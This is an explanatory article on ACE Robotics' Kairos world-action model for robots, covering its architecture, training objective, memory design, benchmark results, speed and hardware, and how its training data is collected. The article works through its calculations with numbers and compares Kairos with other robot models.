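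The robot also needed a lot of help. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the final one, and the software switched from one photograph to the next on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Planning further ahead would be harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with their length.

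Some newer systems let a shopkeeper say "second shelf" instead of supplying three photographs, because a vision-language model proposes the movements. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a system that runs such proposals through a world model and improves them before the robot moves. The paper compares this system with the same planner acting on its first proposals, and attributes the improvement to imagination and search. The simpler planner was given written warnings about common mistakes, which made it harder to beat.

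### Generating data to practise on

A world model can also help without running on the robot. Developers can use it to generate videos of tasks that nobody has recorded, then train a policy on them. The videos contain no motor commands, so another model has to infer the movements that would have produced them. The obvious risk is that the policy will learn incorrect physics from the videos, such as that bottles can pass through each other.

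ACE built Kairos partly for this purpose. *Kairos* reports scores on DreamGen Bench, a test of whether generated robot videos follow instructions and obey physical laws. The paper cites research showing that models with higher scores also tend to produce better training data for policies. But that is a correlation across models, and the paper lists using Kairos's own videos to improve a real robot's policy as future work.

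### Inside Kairos

The main use of Kairos on a robot differs from both of these because Kairos is a world-action model and can produce the movements itself. Some world-action models generate a video first, then work out which movements would produce what the video shows. Others generate the video and the movements at the same time. Kairos learns to predict both but can generate the movements without the video.

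A vision-language model turns the instruction and the camera image into features that condition every later stage. This stage connects the words "second shelf" to a particular part of the scene. The open version of Kairos uses Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, for this. Separately, an encoder compresses the camera frames into tokens, the small blocks of numbers that a transformer works on.

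The tokens go into the Video DiT. DiT stands for diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until a picture or video is left. The Video DiT produces frames showing what should happen next, such as the arm moving towards the shelf and the bottle sliding into place. A smaller network with the same design, the Action DiT, runs alongside it and produces a sequence of robot movements. ACE starts the Action DiT's training from a shrunken version of the Video DiT's weights, so the smaller network begins with some of what the larger one has learned about motion.

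The two networks share information through attention, the operation by which a transformer updates each token using information from others. An attention mask is a rule about which tokens can draw on which. In Kairos the rule is roughly this:

- Tokens for past frames draw only on other past frames.
- Tokens for future frames draw on past frames and on other future frames.
- Tokens for future actions draw on past frames and on other future actions.

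The action tokens never draw on the future frames, which are available during training because they are part of the recording. If the action tokens could draw on them, the Action DiT could learn to infer each movement from frames that already show it. When the robot was at work, it would then have to generate those frames before it could move.

With the mask in place, the robot can leave out the future frames without changing the other results, because no other part of the computation uses them. The Video DiT still processes the past frames, and the Action DiT produces the movements. ACE's developers expect this to save a lot of computation, since a few seconds of movement take far fewer tokens than a few seconds of video. They haven't yet published how much time it saves in Kairos.

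Learning to predict video can still improve the robot's movements, because the video and action predictions depend on the same processing of the past frames. To predict that a bottle will topple, the Video DiT has to detect the bottle's tilt in the current image. The Action DiT can then use the same representation of the tilt.

The mask comes from Fast-WAM, which also prevented its future frames from drawing on the action tokens. *Kairos* doesn't mention any link from action tokens to future frames when it describes the mask. If there is none, the video that Kairos generates shows a likely continuation given the instruction, and it would be the same whichever movement the robot was considering. Kairos then couldn't compare approaching the shelf from the front with approaching it from the side, which would make it less of a world model than V-JEPA 2 in one important respect. *Kairos* describes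 joint training as the groundwork for such comparisons and lists testing them as future work.

### The training objective, with numbers

Kairos learns through flow matching, a method of training a network to turn noise into data. Take a piece of real data z₀, which could be compressed video or a sequence of movements, and some random noise ε of the same size. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

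z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 this is the clean data, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t increases, the mixture changes at a constant rate of ε − z₀, which researchers call the velocity. The network receives the mixture z_t, the value of t and the context c (the instruction, the past frames and so on), and has to output that velocity. Its loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖v(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

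In a simplified example with only one number, the operator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left, so z₀ = 2. The noise is ε = −1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the correct output is ε − z₀ = −1 − 2 = −3. If the network outputs −2.6, it is off by 0.4 and the loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

To produce a movement, the robot runs the process backwards. It starts at t = 1 with random noise, say −1 again, and moves to t = 0 in four equal steps, subtracting a quarter of the predicted velocity at each one. With the correct velocity of −3, the number goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and then 2, the operator's movement. If the predicted velocity is −2.6 at every step, the number ends at 1.6 and the gripper stops 4 millimetres short.

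Flow matching starts from noise because there is often more than one good movement. If half the operators went around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would steer straight into it. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different movements, and each can be sensible.

Kairos trains on video and actions at once by adding the two losses:

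L_joint = L_video + λ·L_action

The weight λ sets how much an error in the movement counts compared with an error in the video. If the video loss in the example were 0.30 and λ were 0.5, the joint loss would be 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.38. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to reduce this total.

This total does not measure whether the bottle ended up on the shelf. A 4-millimetre error adds 0.16 to the total whether the gripper is in mid-air, where the error makes no difference, or closing on a bottle's neck, where it may break the glass.

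### Control-sufficient states and regret

ACE's developers recognise this gap, and much of *Kairos* is about what the model should optimise instead. They argue that a robot needs a "control-sufficient state", a summary of its observations and actions so far that keeps only what could affect its next decisions. For the shelf, that state would include where the bottles are, how firmly the gripper is holding one and how much of the crate is left, but not the pattern on the floor.

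They measure the quality of a summary by its regret. Let J be the expected cost of a plan, counting things like failure, collisions and time spent recovering. Let H be the full history and Z the summary made from it. Then:

Regret = (lowest average J when planning from Z) − (lowest average J when planning from H)

Regret is the extra penalty that even the best possible planner incurs because the summary left something out. Suppose that one bottle in ten has a loose cap, and that earlier camera images show which. Lifting a bottle by the cap has a penalty of 0 if the cap is tight and 10 if it is loose, because the water spills. Lifting it by the body is slower and always has a penalty of 2. A planner with the full history lifts the loose-capped bottles by the body and the rest by the cap, for an average penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the summary has dropped the information about which caps are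 loose, the best plan is to lift every bottle by the cap, for an average penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It would be zero if the summary had dropped only the colour of the caps.

This definition is useful for thinking about what a robot should remember, but a robot with low regret can still perform badly. The definition compares the summary with the history, so it doesn't count information that never entered the history. If a robot drops half its bottles because it has no touch sensors, its regret can still be zero. The definition also assumes the best possible planner, and the Action DiT may be much worse than that.

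Training doesn't minimise regret directly either, as the developers acknowledge. The flow-matching loss rewards accurate prediction, and they hope that a network that predicts well will have kept the right information. Training takes account of how bad an outcome is only in its last stage. There the developers pair two outcomes of the same task, one smooth and one involving a slip, an unsafe contact or a failure, and adjust the model to favour the smooth one. The method resembles direct preference optimisation, which chatbot developers use to make good answers more likely than bad ones. It pushes the model towards better outcomes without calculating how bad each one is. Nobody has yet measured on a real robot whether Kairos lowers regret.

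### How much learning from video helps

The developers tested whether training Kairos to predict video improves its actions. They used LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions such as lighting, camera angle and wording. Kairos succeeded in 65.8% of trials when they trained only the Action DiT, and in 89.0% when they trained the model to predict video and actions together.

A gain of 23 points is large, but this comparison changes two things at once. Training only the Action DiT removes the video loss and also freezes the much larger Video DiT, so it can't adapt to the new tasks. Some of the gain may come from that adaptation rather than from predicting the future.

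Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing only the video loss from Fast-WAM and keeping its architecture the same. Success fell from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO, the original benchmark without the altered conditions, and from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots. On the real towel-folding task, the version without the video loss succeeded only 10% of the time, far behind the others. This suggests that video prediction helps by perhaps 4 to 8 points in simulation and possibly by much more on a real robot handling something floppy, although the real-robot evidence comes from a single task.

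### Whether the robot has to imagine the future while it works

The same researchers tested whether a robot benefits from generating video of the future as it acts, or only from having learned to do so in training. They built two versions of Fast-WAM that generate video at run time, and neither was consistently better than the version that doesn't. The version without video generation was also much faster, choosing a set of movements in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the slowest version. They concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training.

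ACE's developers also tested Kairos-joint, a variant that restores run-time frame generation by producing future frames alongside actions and letting the actions draw on them. It scored 90.8% on LIBERO-Plus, up from 89.0% for the original. Most of the gain came on tasks with reworded instructions, where success rose from 86.8% to 95.3%. The variant did slightly worse than the original with altered lighting or camera noise. The overall gain of only 1.8 points seems to support the Fast-WAM conclusion that generating future frames at run time is helpful but not essential.

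Two later studies found very different results on less familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared matched models with and without a run-time future. They confirmed that there was little difference on familiar tasks, then made the tasks less familiar. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, did the same with models trained on a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in places the recordings didn't cover. The table gives success rates in per cent.

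| Test | Future skipped | Future generated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 91.8 | 90.6 and 91.3 | Yuan and colleagues |
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.6 | 98.5 and 98.0 | Yuan and colleagues |
| LIBERO-Plus, after fine-tuning on it | 89.0 | 90.8 | *Kairos* |
| LIBERO-Plus, without fine-tuning on it | 53.8 | 67.7 | Zhou and colleagues |
| New tasks, after video of them without actions | 5.9 | 69.9 | Zhou and colleagues |
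| Three tasks in unfamiliar simulated scenes | 9.2 | 96.7 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Three tasks on a real robot in an unfamiliar place | 13.3 | 80.0 | Kapoor and colleagues |

The differences are small in the first three rows, where the models had trained on the kind of situation they were tested in, and large in the last four. Kairos is among the first three because ACE fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Plus before testing it there, so the altered lighting and wording weren't really new to it. Its gain of 1.8 points is therefore what we would expect from the other studies for familiar conditions, and is little guide to how much worse Kairos would do in an unfamiliar shop if it skipped predicting the future. Kairos may lose less than these research models because its earlier training was much broader, but its developers haven't published a test of this.

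When the real robot had to put three blocks in a bowl, the model that skipped predicting the future placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or didn't try again after missing a block once. Yet the underlying video model could generate plausible videos of the same scenes, so the network contained knowledge that the part choosing the movements wasn't fully using.

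Kapoor and colleagues also tested π0.5, a VLA, in the unfamiliar simulated scenes, and it succeeded 65.0% of the time. That was far better than the world-action model that didn't generate the future, but well below the one that did. This is some of the best evidence for Wang's view that world models generalise better than VLAs, but it applies only to robots that use the world model while they work. The results come from three pick-and-place tasks, with 20 trials each under most settings, so the exact percentages could easily shift.

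Finishing the video doesn't seem necessary. Zhou and colleagues took a model that normally refines its imagined future over ten steps and stopped it after the first, when the future frames were still pure noise. This kept nearly all the benefit. They think the useful part is the network's preparation for generating a future, and that the finished picture adds very little. Their own model, Simple-WAM, runs the video network once on noisy future frames. It scored 79.5% on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark without fine-tuning on it, higher than the version that generated the whole future, and ran 3.8 times as fast.

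Kapoor and colleagues found that a similar shortcut worked on LIBERO-style tasks but fitted their more varied robot data poorly. One pass through an ordinary flow-matching network gives something like the average of all possible futures, which has the same problem as the average of going left and going right. They retrained the video network so that a single pass points to one future, and during training they matched that future to the one the recorded movements had produced. The resulting model, iWAM, succeeded in 93.3% of trials in the unfamiliar simulated scenes. A slightly faster version succeeded in 85.0% of trials on the real robot, about the same as full video generation, with about a sixth of the delay.

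So by choosing this design for speed, ACE may be giving up some of the generality that a ChatGPT moment requires. There are now two ways to get it back that need few extra resources. All of this research appeared within nine months, and both fixes came after Kairos 3.1. ACE could adopt either one well before the end of 2027.

### What Kairos 3.1 added

ACE Robotics published code and weights for Kairos 3.1 on 2 July 2026 and presented it at a conference in Shanghai on 19 July. The biggest change the company describes is that Kairos 3.1 can simulate several possible sequences of movements in parallel and rank them by their predicted chance of success and their cost before sending any instructions to the robot. This is much closer to V-JEPA 2's search than to producing a single set of movements. Ranking them this way requires predictions that depend on the movement being considered, and it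 isn't clear that the mask described in the technical report allows this. ACE hasn't explained whether it changed the mask or does the ranking some other way, for example in a simulator.

The new version also takes in force and touch signals. This matters for the regret argument because a model can't preserve information it never received, such as signs that a bottle is slipping. ACE also added a system that generates whole simulated homes, based on 300,000 Chinese floor plans and 8,700 3D objects with physical properties.

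Finally, Kairos 3.1 is supposed to check its own work. If one step of doing the laundry goes wrong, the robot can identify that step and restart from there. ACE gives the example of a robot that failed to pick something up with three fingers, switched to four and succeeded, but one example doesn't show how often this works.

There is little outside evidence for any of these additions yet. The 7 July version of the technical report still lists predicting failures and comparing alternative movements among the things that ACE has to validate. The company released weights for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the model it timed for the announcement has 8 billion. According to the model card for *Kairos*, one set of the 3.1 weights generates video, and the other two predict actions for RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO-Plus. The card describes those actions as coming from "visual observations and task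 context", with no mention of touch. Outside researchers can use these weights to check ACE's scores in simulation, but not to test whether ranking imagined movements helps a real robot stack a shelf.

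## How the model keeps track of a task and answers in time

A robot restocking a shelf often has to remember things it can't see. The crate leaves the camera's view when the robot turns to the shelf, and the bottles at the front hide the ones behind. The robot also has to choose its next movement quickly, but the usual way of giving a transformer a longer memory slows it down.

Ordinary attention compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the recording's length. Suppose each second of video becomes 5,000 tokens. A 5-second clip then has 25,000 tokens and 625 million pairs to compare. A 15-second clip has nine times as many pairs, and a ten-minute recording has 14,400 times as many.

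Giving a model only the last few seconds of images saves computation, but *Kairos* includes a proof that this must sometimes fail. Suppose a robot put a bottle in one of two identical cupboards a few minutes ago, each equally likely, and its recent images show only two closed doors. Count the left cupboard as 1 and the right as 0. The best answer a model can give from the recent images alone is 0.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25, while a model that keeps a record of where the bottle went can have an error of zero. More parameters or training wouldn't help the first model, because its input doesn't show which cupboard holds the bottle.

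The proof shows that a robot needs memory, but not that one kind is better than another. A written note reading "left cupboard" would be enough.

### Three ranges of attention

ACE's solution is to build the Video DiT, the part of Kairos that predicts future frames, from three kinds of attention block.

In sliding-window attention, each token draws only on tokens from a few neighbouring frames. This is enough for fast events, such as a bottle slipping or a finger making contact.

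Dilated sliding-window attention reaches further back by skipping frames. With a dilation of 6, the software splits the frames into six groups, with frames 1, 7, 13 and so on in the first, and applies the same window within each group. If the window held five frames, it would span 25 frames instead of five, for about the same amount of computation. Kairos uses dilations of 6 and 12. ACE's developers intend these blocks for events such as the end of one subtask and the start of the next.

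Gated linear attention, which has no window, keeps a running summary of everything so far in a table of numbers that it updates at each step. The table never grows, so a step takes the same amount of computation after ten minutes as after ten seconds, and the total rises in proportion to the length of the recording. Gated linear attention is also the only part of the Video DiT designed to carry information across the whole recording, so the robot can remember the cupboard without a written note only if the information survives in this table.

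### How the memory changes

The table is a matrix, S. The network stores information in it as pairs of keys and values. A key works like a label, such as "where the bottle is", and the value is what the network files under it. (Real keys and values are lists of numbers that the network learns, and they rarely have such tidy meanings.) At each step the network first looks up what it already has under the current key, then corrects it:

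v_old = S_(t−1)·k

S_t = a·S_(t−1) + b·(v − v_old)·kᵀ

- S_(t−1) is the memory before the step, and S_t is the memory after it.
- k is the current key, and kᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row, which makes the product a matrix of the same shape as S.
- v is the new value, and v_old is the value already stored under that key.
- b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one.
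- a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the whole memory survives the step.

The network recomputes k, v, a and b from each input. To read the memory, it multiplies S_t by a query, q, which works like a key.

In the simplest case, everything is a single number. If the memory holds 0.2, the key is 1, and the robot now sees that the value should be 1.0, then the old value is v_old = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With b = 0.9 and a = 0.95, the new memory is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.19 + 0.72 = 0.91. Older kinds of linear attention added the new value to the old one, which would give 1.2, a mixture of the bottle's old and new positions.

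The factor a also determines how quickly the memory fades. If a stayed at 0.95 and the network wrote nothing more under that key, the stored value would halve about every 14 steps. At 0.999, halving would take almost 700 steps. The network can learn to keep the factor close to 1 when something is worth remembering, but the factor applies to the whole table, so the network would keep a lot of clutter too.

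ACE's developers prove that, under certain assumptions, errors in this memory can't grow without limit. If each step adds an error of at most ξ, and the update multiplies existing errors by at most ρ, the total levels off at ξ/(1 − ρ) or below. With ρ = 0.95, that is 20ξ. But an update that shrinks every old error also shrinks the correct information in memory. After 100 steps at ρ = 0.95, less than 1% of the difference between a memory of "left cupboard" and one of "right cupboard" would remain. At ρ = 0.999, about 90% would remain, but the limit on the error would rise to 1,000ξ. The proof therefore can't guarantee both a tight limit on errors and a long memory, and only experiments can show how much of each Kairos achieves.

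### The 15-second test

The main experiment on this uses PAI-Bench, a collection of real-world scenes for testing video generators. Each model receives a starting image and a description, and generates what happens next. Half of the score measures picture quality and consistency, and the other half comes from automated questions about whether the right things happened. ACE's developers ran the test with 5-second and 15-second clips.

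| Model | Parameters | Overall, 5 s | Overall, 15 s | Robot scenes, 5 s | Robot scenes, 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 4 billion | 80.8 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 80.4 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 2 billion | 81.0 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 72.8 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 14 billion | 81.0 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 68.1 |

Kairos was level with its rivals on 5-second clips and ahead on 15-second clips, because its score fell by 0.9 points while theirs fell by 2.6 to 4.8. The gap is much wider in robot scenes, where the rivals lost 8 to 12 points. Some of the movement is probably noise, since Kairos's score for driving scenes rose by 2.3 points on the longer clips for no obvious reason, but the rivals' losses in robot scenes are too large to dismiss as noise.

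It is harder to tell whether the three-part attention is responsible. The models also differ in their training data, and the developers haven't tested Kairos with one kind of attention removed, an experiment they list as future work. The benchmark doesn't cover hidden objects or finished subtasks, so a model could score well by keeping the background steady.

The developers also didn't score anything longer than 15 seconds, which is too short for a robot to load a washing machine. SenseTime's *72x Faster Inference and 7-Minute Long Video Generation* describes a seven-minute video of a robot tidying a table, loading the laundry and preparing breakfast with cereal and milk. An agent, a layer of software above the video model, broke the instructions into parts and refined the results. The agent could keep track of the chores in writing, so the video's coherence doesn't show that the memory table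 held anything for seven minutes. The video is also a single demonstration with no score.

This division of labour may be sensible for a real robot. A written list is a good place to record that the socks are already in the machine, and the table only has to cover the gaps between entries. According to 机器人前瞻, Kairos 3.1 works somewhat like this, with a separate model, ACE-Brain-0.5, breaking up long tasks and checking each step. A robot's ability to finish the 19-step laundry therefore depends heavily on ACE-Brain-0.5. In *Kairos*, maintaining a state as a real robot repeatedly acts and observes is still a future goal.

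### How fast Kairos generates video

The more immediate benefit of attention that uses less compute is speed. The model card for *Kairos* lists timings for a 5-second clip at 720p on Nvidia's A800, a data-centre chip made for the Chinese market.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | One chip | Four chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 4 billion | 23.5 GB | 43.3 s | 9.5 s |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 23.4 GB | 201.0 s | 85.0 s |
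| Cosmos 2.5 | 14 billion | 70.2 GB | 2,526.0 s | 687.2 s |
| LingBot | 28 billion | 46.1 GB | 5,525.0 s | 1,436.0 s |

SenseTime advertises Kairos as 72 times faster than Cosmos 2.5, which matches the four-chip column (687.2 / 9.5 ≈ 72). On one chip, Kairos is about 58 times faster. Kairos ran 4.6 times as fast on four chips as on one. Sharing the work should make it at most four times as fast, so the four-chip setup presumably had some other optimisation.

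Both figures compare Kairos with a model more than three times its size. Wan 2.2 is closer in size, and Kairos is 4.6 to 8.9 times faster, which is still a big improvement for a model with similar scores. The gap widens as clips get longer and sharper, as expected if the computation Kairos needs grows in proportion to length and the other models' computation grows faster.

According to the model card, the clip lasts 5 seconds, so Kairos's generation time of 9.5 seconds is nearly twice the clip's length. SenseTime, however, calls the job a "ten-second generation task", which would make it slightly faster than real time.

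A smaller, faster version does generate video faster than real time on four A800 GPUs, producing a 5-second clip at 480p in 3.0 seconds. On one A800, the same clip takes 11.7 seconds. On a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it takes 11.4 seconds and uses 13.9 GB of memory. This speed matters most for producing training videos in bulk, which doesn't have to happen in real time.

### Distilling many steps into four

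That faster version relies on step distillation, which cuts the number of steps Kairos needs to turn noise into a video. Four steps were enough in the earlier gripper example because the correct velocity was constant. A real model's predicted velocity changes along the way because a very noisy input could match many different videos. Large steps overshoot where the path curves, so these models often need dozens or even hundreds of steps.

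ACE's developers trained a "student" version to imitate the original model, the "teacher", while turning noise into video in four steps. One part of the training brings the range of videos the student produces closer to the teacher's. The other trains the student to reach the same finished video from either of two neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to video.

The developers added the second part because the first part alone sometimes made the student's videos repetitive, with plainer backgrounds and too little movement. Too little movement would be particularly bad for a robot, since the model might predict that a nudged bottle will stay upright. The developers judge the final student comparable to the teacher based on sample videos, but they haven't published a numerical comparison, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the problem remains.

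### How quickly a robot has to react

Even 3 seconds is too long when a bottle is slipping. To control a robot, Kairos can skip the video and produce only movements. When it launched Kairos 3.1, ACE Robotics said the 8-billion-parameter version had a delay of 125 milliseconds in internal tests on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots.

This is the closest thing to a published action-only delay, since ACE compares the figure with VLAs, and the distilled model takes seconds to generate video even on much larger machines. ACE hasn't specified how many camera images the model processed or how many movements it produced in that time. The table compares the figure with those of other models on the same computer.

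| Model | Type | Parameters | Delay on Jetson Thor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos 3.1 | World-action model | 8 billion | 125 ms | ACE Robotics |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World-action model | 16 billion | 6,486 ms | 凤凰网科技 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | World-action model | 4 billion | 1,530 ms | Nvidia |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 3 billion | 126 ms, or 40 ms optimised | Jetson AI Lab |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 44 ms optimised | *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX* |

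ACE prefers to compare Kairos with Cosmos 3 Nano, over which 凤凰网科技's *大晓机器人发布开悟世界模型3.1 平均推理延迟为125毫秒* (2026) reports a 52-fold speed advantage. The advantage is about 12-fold over the smaller Cosmos 3 Edge, which Nvidia built to run on robots. 机器人前瞻 also reports that Kairos has an edge over π0.5, but that can't be true of every version. *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7* describes how an independent developer rewrote π0.5's low-level code and got it down to 44 milliseconds, nearly three times as fast as Kairos.

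Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes how engineers cut the model's delay from 126 milliseconds to 40 with no measurable loss of task success. They stored most of the model's numbers in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, and stopped it from repeating calculations that stay the same at every denoising step. Kairos's 125-millisecond delay was measured at 16 bits, so ACE may be able to shorten it in the same way. The tests used different cameras and settings, so small differences between their results are meaningless, but a threefold difference is probably real.

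Robots tolerate these delays by working in chunks. The model outputs a short series of movements and computes the next series while the robot carries out the current one. In Nvidia's tutorial for Cosmos 3 Edge, 32 movements at 15 a second last 2.13 seconds, and the next 32 take 1.53 seconds to compute, so the arm doesn't have to stop between chunks.

A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly. Suppose a bottle slips from the gripper just after the camera has taken a picture. The model finishes its current computation before it processes a new picture, so the worst-case reaction time is about twice the delay of one computation. For Kairos that is 250 milliseconds, in which a falling bottle drops about 31 centimetres. For a VLA with a 40-millisecond delay it is 80 milliseconds and 3 centimetres. With Cosmos 3 Edge, the bottle would hit the floor well before the robot responded. A faster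 layer of software can tighten the grip in the meantime, but it can't switch the robot to a different bottle.

Kairos is fast enough for stacking shelves, folding laundry and similar work, where the robot mostly sets the pace. It isn't fast enough to catch things, and there is little sign that ACE needs it to be.

Imagining the future, which helped other world-action models so much in unfamiliar places, is harder to fit into the available time, and comparing several futures is harder still. SenseTime reports a ratio of 1:1.5 for video generation on Jetson Thor with the earlier Kairos 3.0, which seems to mean 1.5 seconds of computing for each second of video. At that rate, imagining 5 seconds of one option takes 7.5 seconds. *Kairos* mentions a mode that needs less computing because it compares options without producing finished pictures, but gives no timings for it.

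A robot can wait that long between steps when nothing around it is moving. In ACE's example of switching from three fingers to four, which 机器人前瞻 describes as an attempt to open a fridge, the door wasn't moving. Comparing futures during a slip would have to be much faster. The shortcuts in iWAM and Simple-WAM help, and so does better software. *FlashRT* reports cutting a 5-billion-parameter world model's ten-step run from about 1.2 seconds to 200 milliseconds, with a target of around 100 milliseconds on consumer graphics cards. If others can repeat that on a robot's own computer, speed is unlikely to prevent a breakthrough by the end of 2027.

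### Nvidia's chips and China's

Running the model on the robot avoids depending on a network connection, but the computer has to fit inside the body and share its battery. Nvidia's Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory and a power limit of 130 watts. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 16 GB, so memory isn't the constraint. The model card for *Kairos 3.0* claimed it was the industry's first open-source world model to run in real time on a robot, but reported timings only for the A800 and RTX 5090 GPUs.

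ACE has also been adapting Kairos to Chinese chips. SenseTime lists MetaX, Hygon and Biren as compatible, and the current model card includes a software package for MetaX's C500. The Hygon adaptation is the best documented. Gasgoo's *ACE ROBOTICS and HYGON Adapt World Model to China-Made Computing Hardware* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 ACE and Hygon announced that one Hygon accelerator could generate a 480p video in 12.42 seconds. They said this was 94.2% of the speed of a comparable foreign chip, up from 62% when they first got the model running.

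They didn't name the foreign chip, but dividing the A800's 11.7 seconds by 12.42 gives the same 94.2%. If that is the comparison, Hygon has nearly caught up with a design Nvidia introduced in 2020. The rise from 62% came from better software on the same hardware, which suggests ACE could move its video generation to Chinese chips without losing much speed. Gasgoo notes that the companies still have to test performance under other workloads and in real use.

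The Hygon systems are appliances and clusters for data centres, so they can produce training videos but can't fit inside a robot. For onboard hardware, the only delay ACE has published is for Nvidia's Jetson Thor.

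## Where the training data is to come from

The developers of language models found most of their training data already written, because people had spent decades putting text online for their own reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. The text also contains the answers needed for training. The software hides the next word, the model guesses it, and the software checks the guess against the real word, so a single page provides hundreds of exercises.

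Robots have no such stock. The web has a vast amount of video of people doing chores, but it doesn't include motor commands. Hongyi Chen, a doctoral student, says in CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* that collecting examples of people handling objects is much harder than gathering text or images. So robot companies have to make much of their data themselves, and they disagree about how much of it needs to involve a robot.

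### What each method records

| Method | What another hour takes | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator | Camera images and the robot's own joint movements | Natural speed, and often touch |
| Simulation | Computing time, once somebody has built the scene | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Whatever the programmed physics gets wrong |
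| Ordinary video | Almost nothing | How people and objects move | Exact finger positions, forces, robot commands |
| Headset video | A headset and its wearer | First-person video and the 3D positions of the hands | Forces, touch, robot commands |
| Hand-held grippers | A cheap device and its user | Video, and movements that a robot's gripper can copy | Anything that takes five fingers |
| Environmental capture | Sensors on somebody already at work | Video and hand positions, plus force and touch if the person wears a sensing glove | The robot's own joints and motors |

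Teleoperation produces the data that fits the robot best, since the robot has already made every movement in it. But each operator needs a robot, and Potter says only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they work slowly and clumsily, and a policy that imitates them learns to be slow too.

Simulations are easy to repeat and work well for teaching balance and walking. They work less well for teaching robots to handle wet bottles and crumpled towels, whose behaviour is hard to program. ACE Robotics says the system it announced with Kairos 3.1 includes 5,000 simulated homes.

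Recording people requires neither a robot nor a physics simulation. *EgoDex* (2025) describes a dataset of headset video, recorded at 30 frames a second, with the 3D pose of the wearer's head, arms, wrists and every finger joint. It calls the method "passively scalable", meaning that people could produce such recordings while doing things they would do anyway. Such video still doesn't record force, as Instrumental's *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* points out. Two people can lift a glass with identical finger positions while one squeezes twice as hard.

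The American startup Generalist collects training data with "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and images while someone does a manual task, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The wearer can do only what the pincers allow, so a robot with a similar gripper can copy most of it. However, nobody can knead dough or button a shirt in the normal way while wearing them.

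### How ACE records people at work

ACE wants to collect training data from people doing tasks with their own hands. zhangxinyue reports that in his December 2025 talk, Wang described a team using first-person cameras, motion capture, and force and touch sensors to record cooking, cleaning, handling objects and moving around rooms. By August 2026 the emphasis was on factories. Wang told Reuters, in an interview carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, that ACE was fitting lightweight sensors to people on real production lines, and he called the efficiency of collection "extremely high". Employers already pay these people for their work, so ACE mainly has to pay for the sensors, access and processing.

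Ambient Capture Engine 2.0, which ACE announced in July 2026, turned this into a standard wireless kit with parts for the head, hands and chest. The glove is the most important part because it is ACE's answer to the complaint that video can't show force. It detects forces down to 0.01 newtons, about the weight of one gram, and measures joint angles to within two degrees. A two-degree error at the knuckle shifts the recorded position of an 8-centimetre finger's tip by about 3 millimetres, which is accurate enough for lifting a crate but may not be for threading a screw.

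The kit can also synchronise more than 20 sensors to within a millisecond. At 30 images a second, consecutive images are 33 milliseconds apart, and a hand moving at one metre a second covers more than 3 centimetres in that time. If the touch readings were even one image ahead of the video, a model would learn that fingers feel a bottle before they reach it.

Version 2.0 added software that does much of the processing after recording. One program reconstructs hand movements even when an object hides the hands or they move quickly. ACE reports a frame-level accuracy of 0.997 for it. If that means three images in a thousand are wrong, there is an error about every 11 seconds, so training on these reconstructions has to tolerate some bad data. Another program converts recordings from different people, devices and robots to shared coordinates and timing, so that movements by a tall worker and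 a short robot arm can go into the same training set. ACE has openly released this second program, along with a dataset of household tasks called ACE-Data-0.

ACE sorts its data into five levels. L1 and L2 are for early training, and L3 and L4 cover known tasks. L5 is the richest, with three-dimensional force and touch readings, recoveries from failure and the variability of open environments. Wang's targets count hours but omit the most important detail, their level. Ten million hours recorded with gloves would be unprecedented in the field. If the ten million hours were head-camera video, with gloves used in one hour out of a hundred, they would contain only 100,000 hours of touch data, and sceptics could still reasonably argue that robots lack feedback from physical contact.

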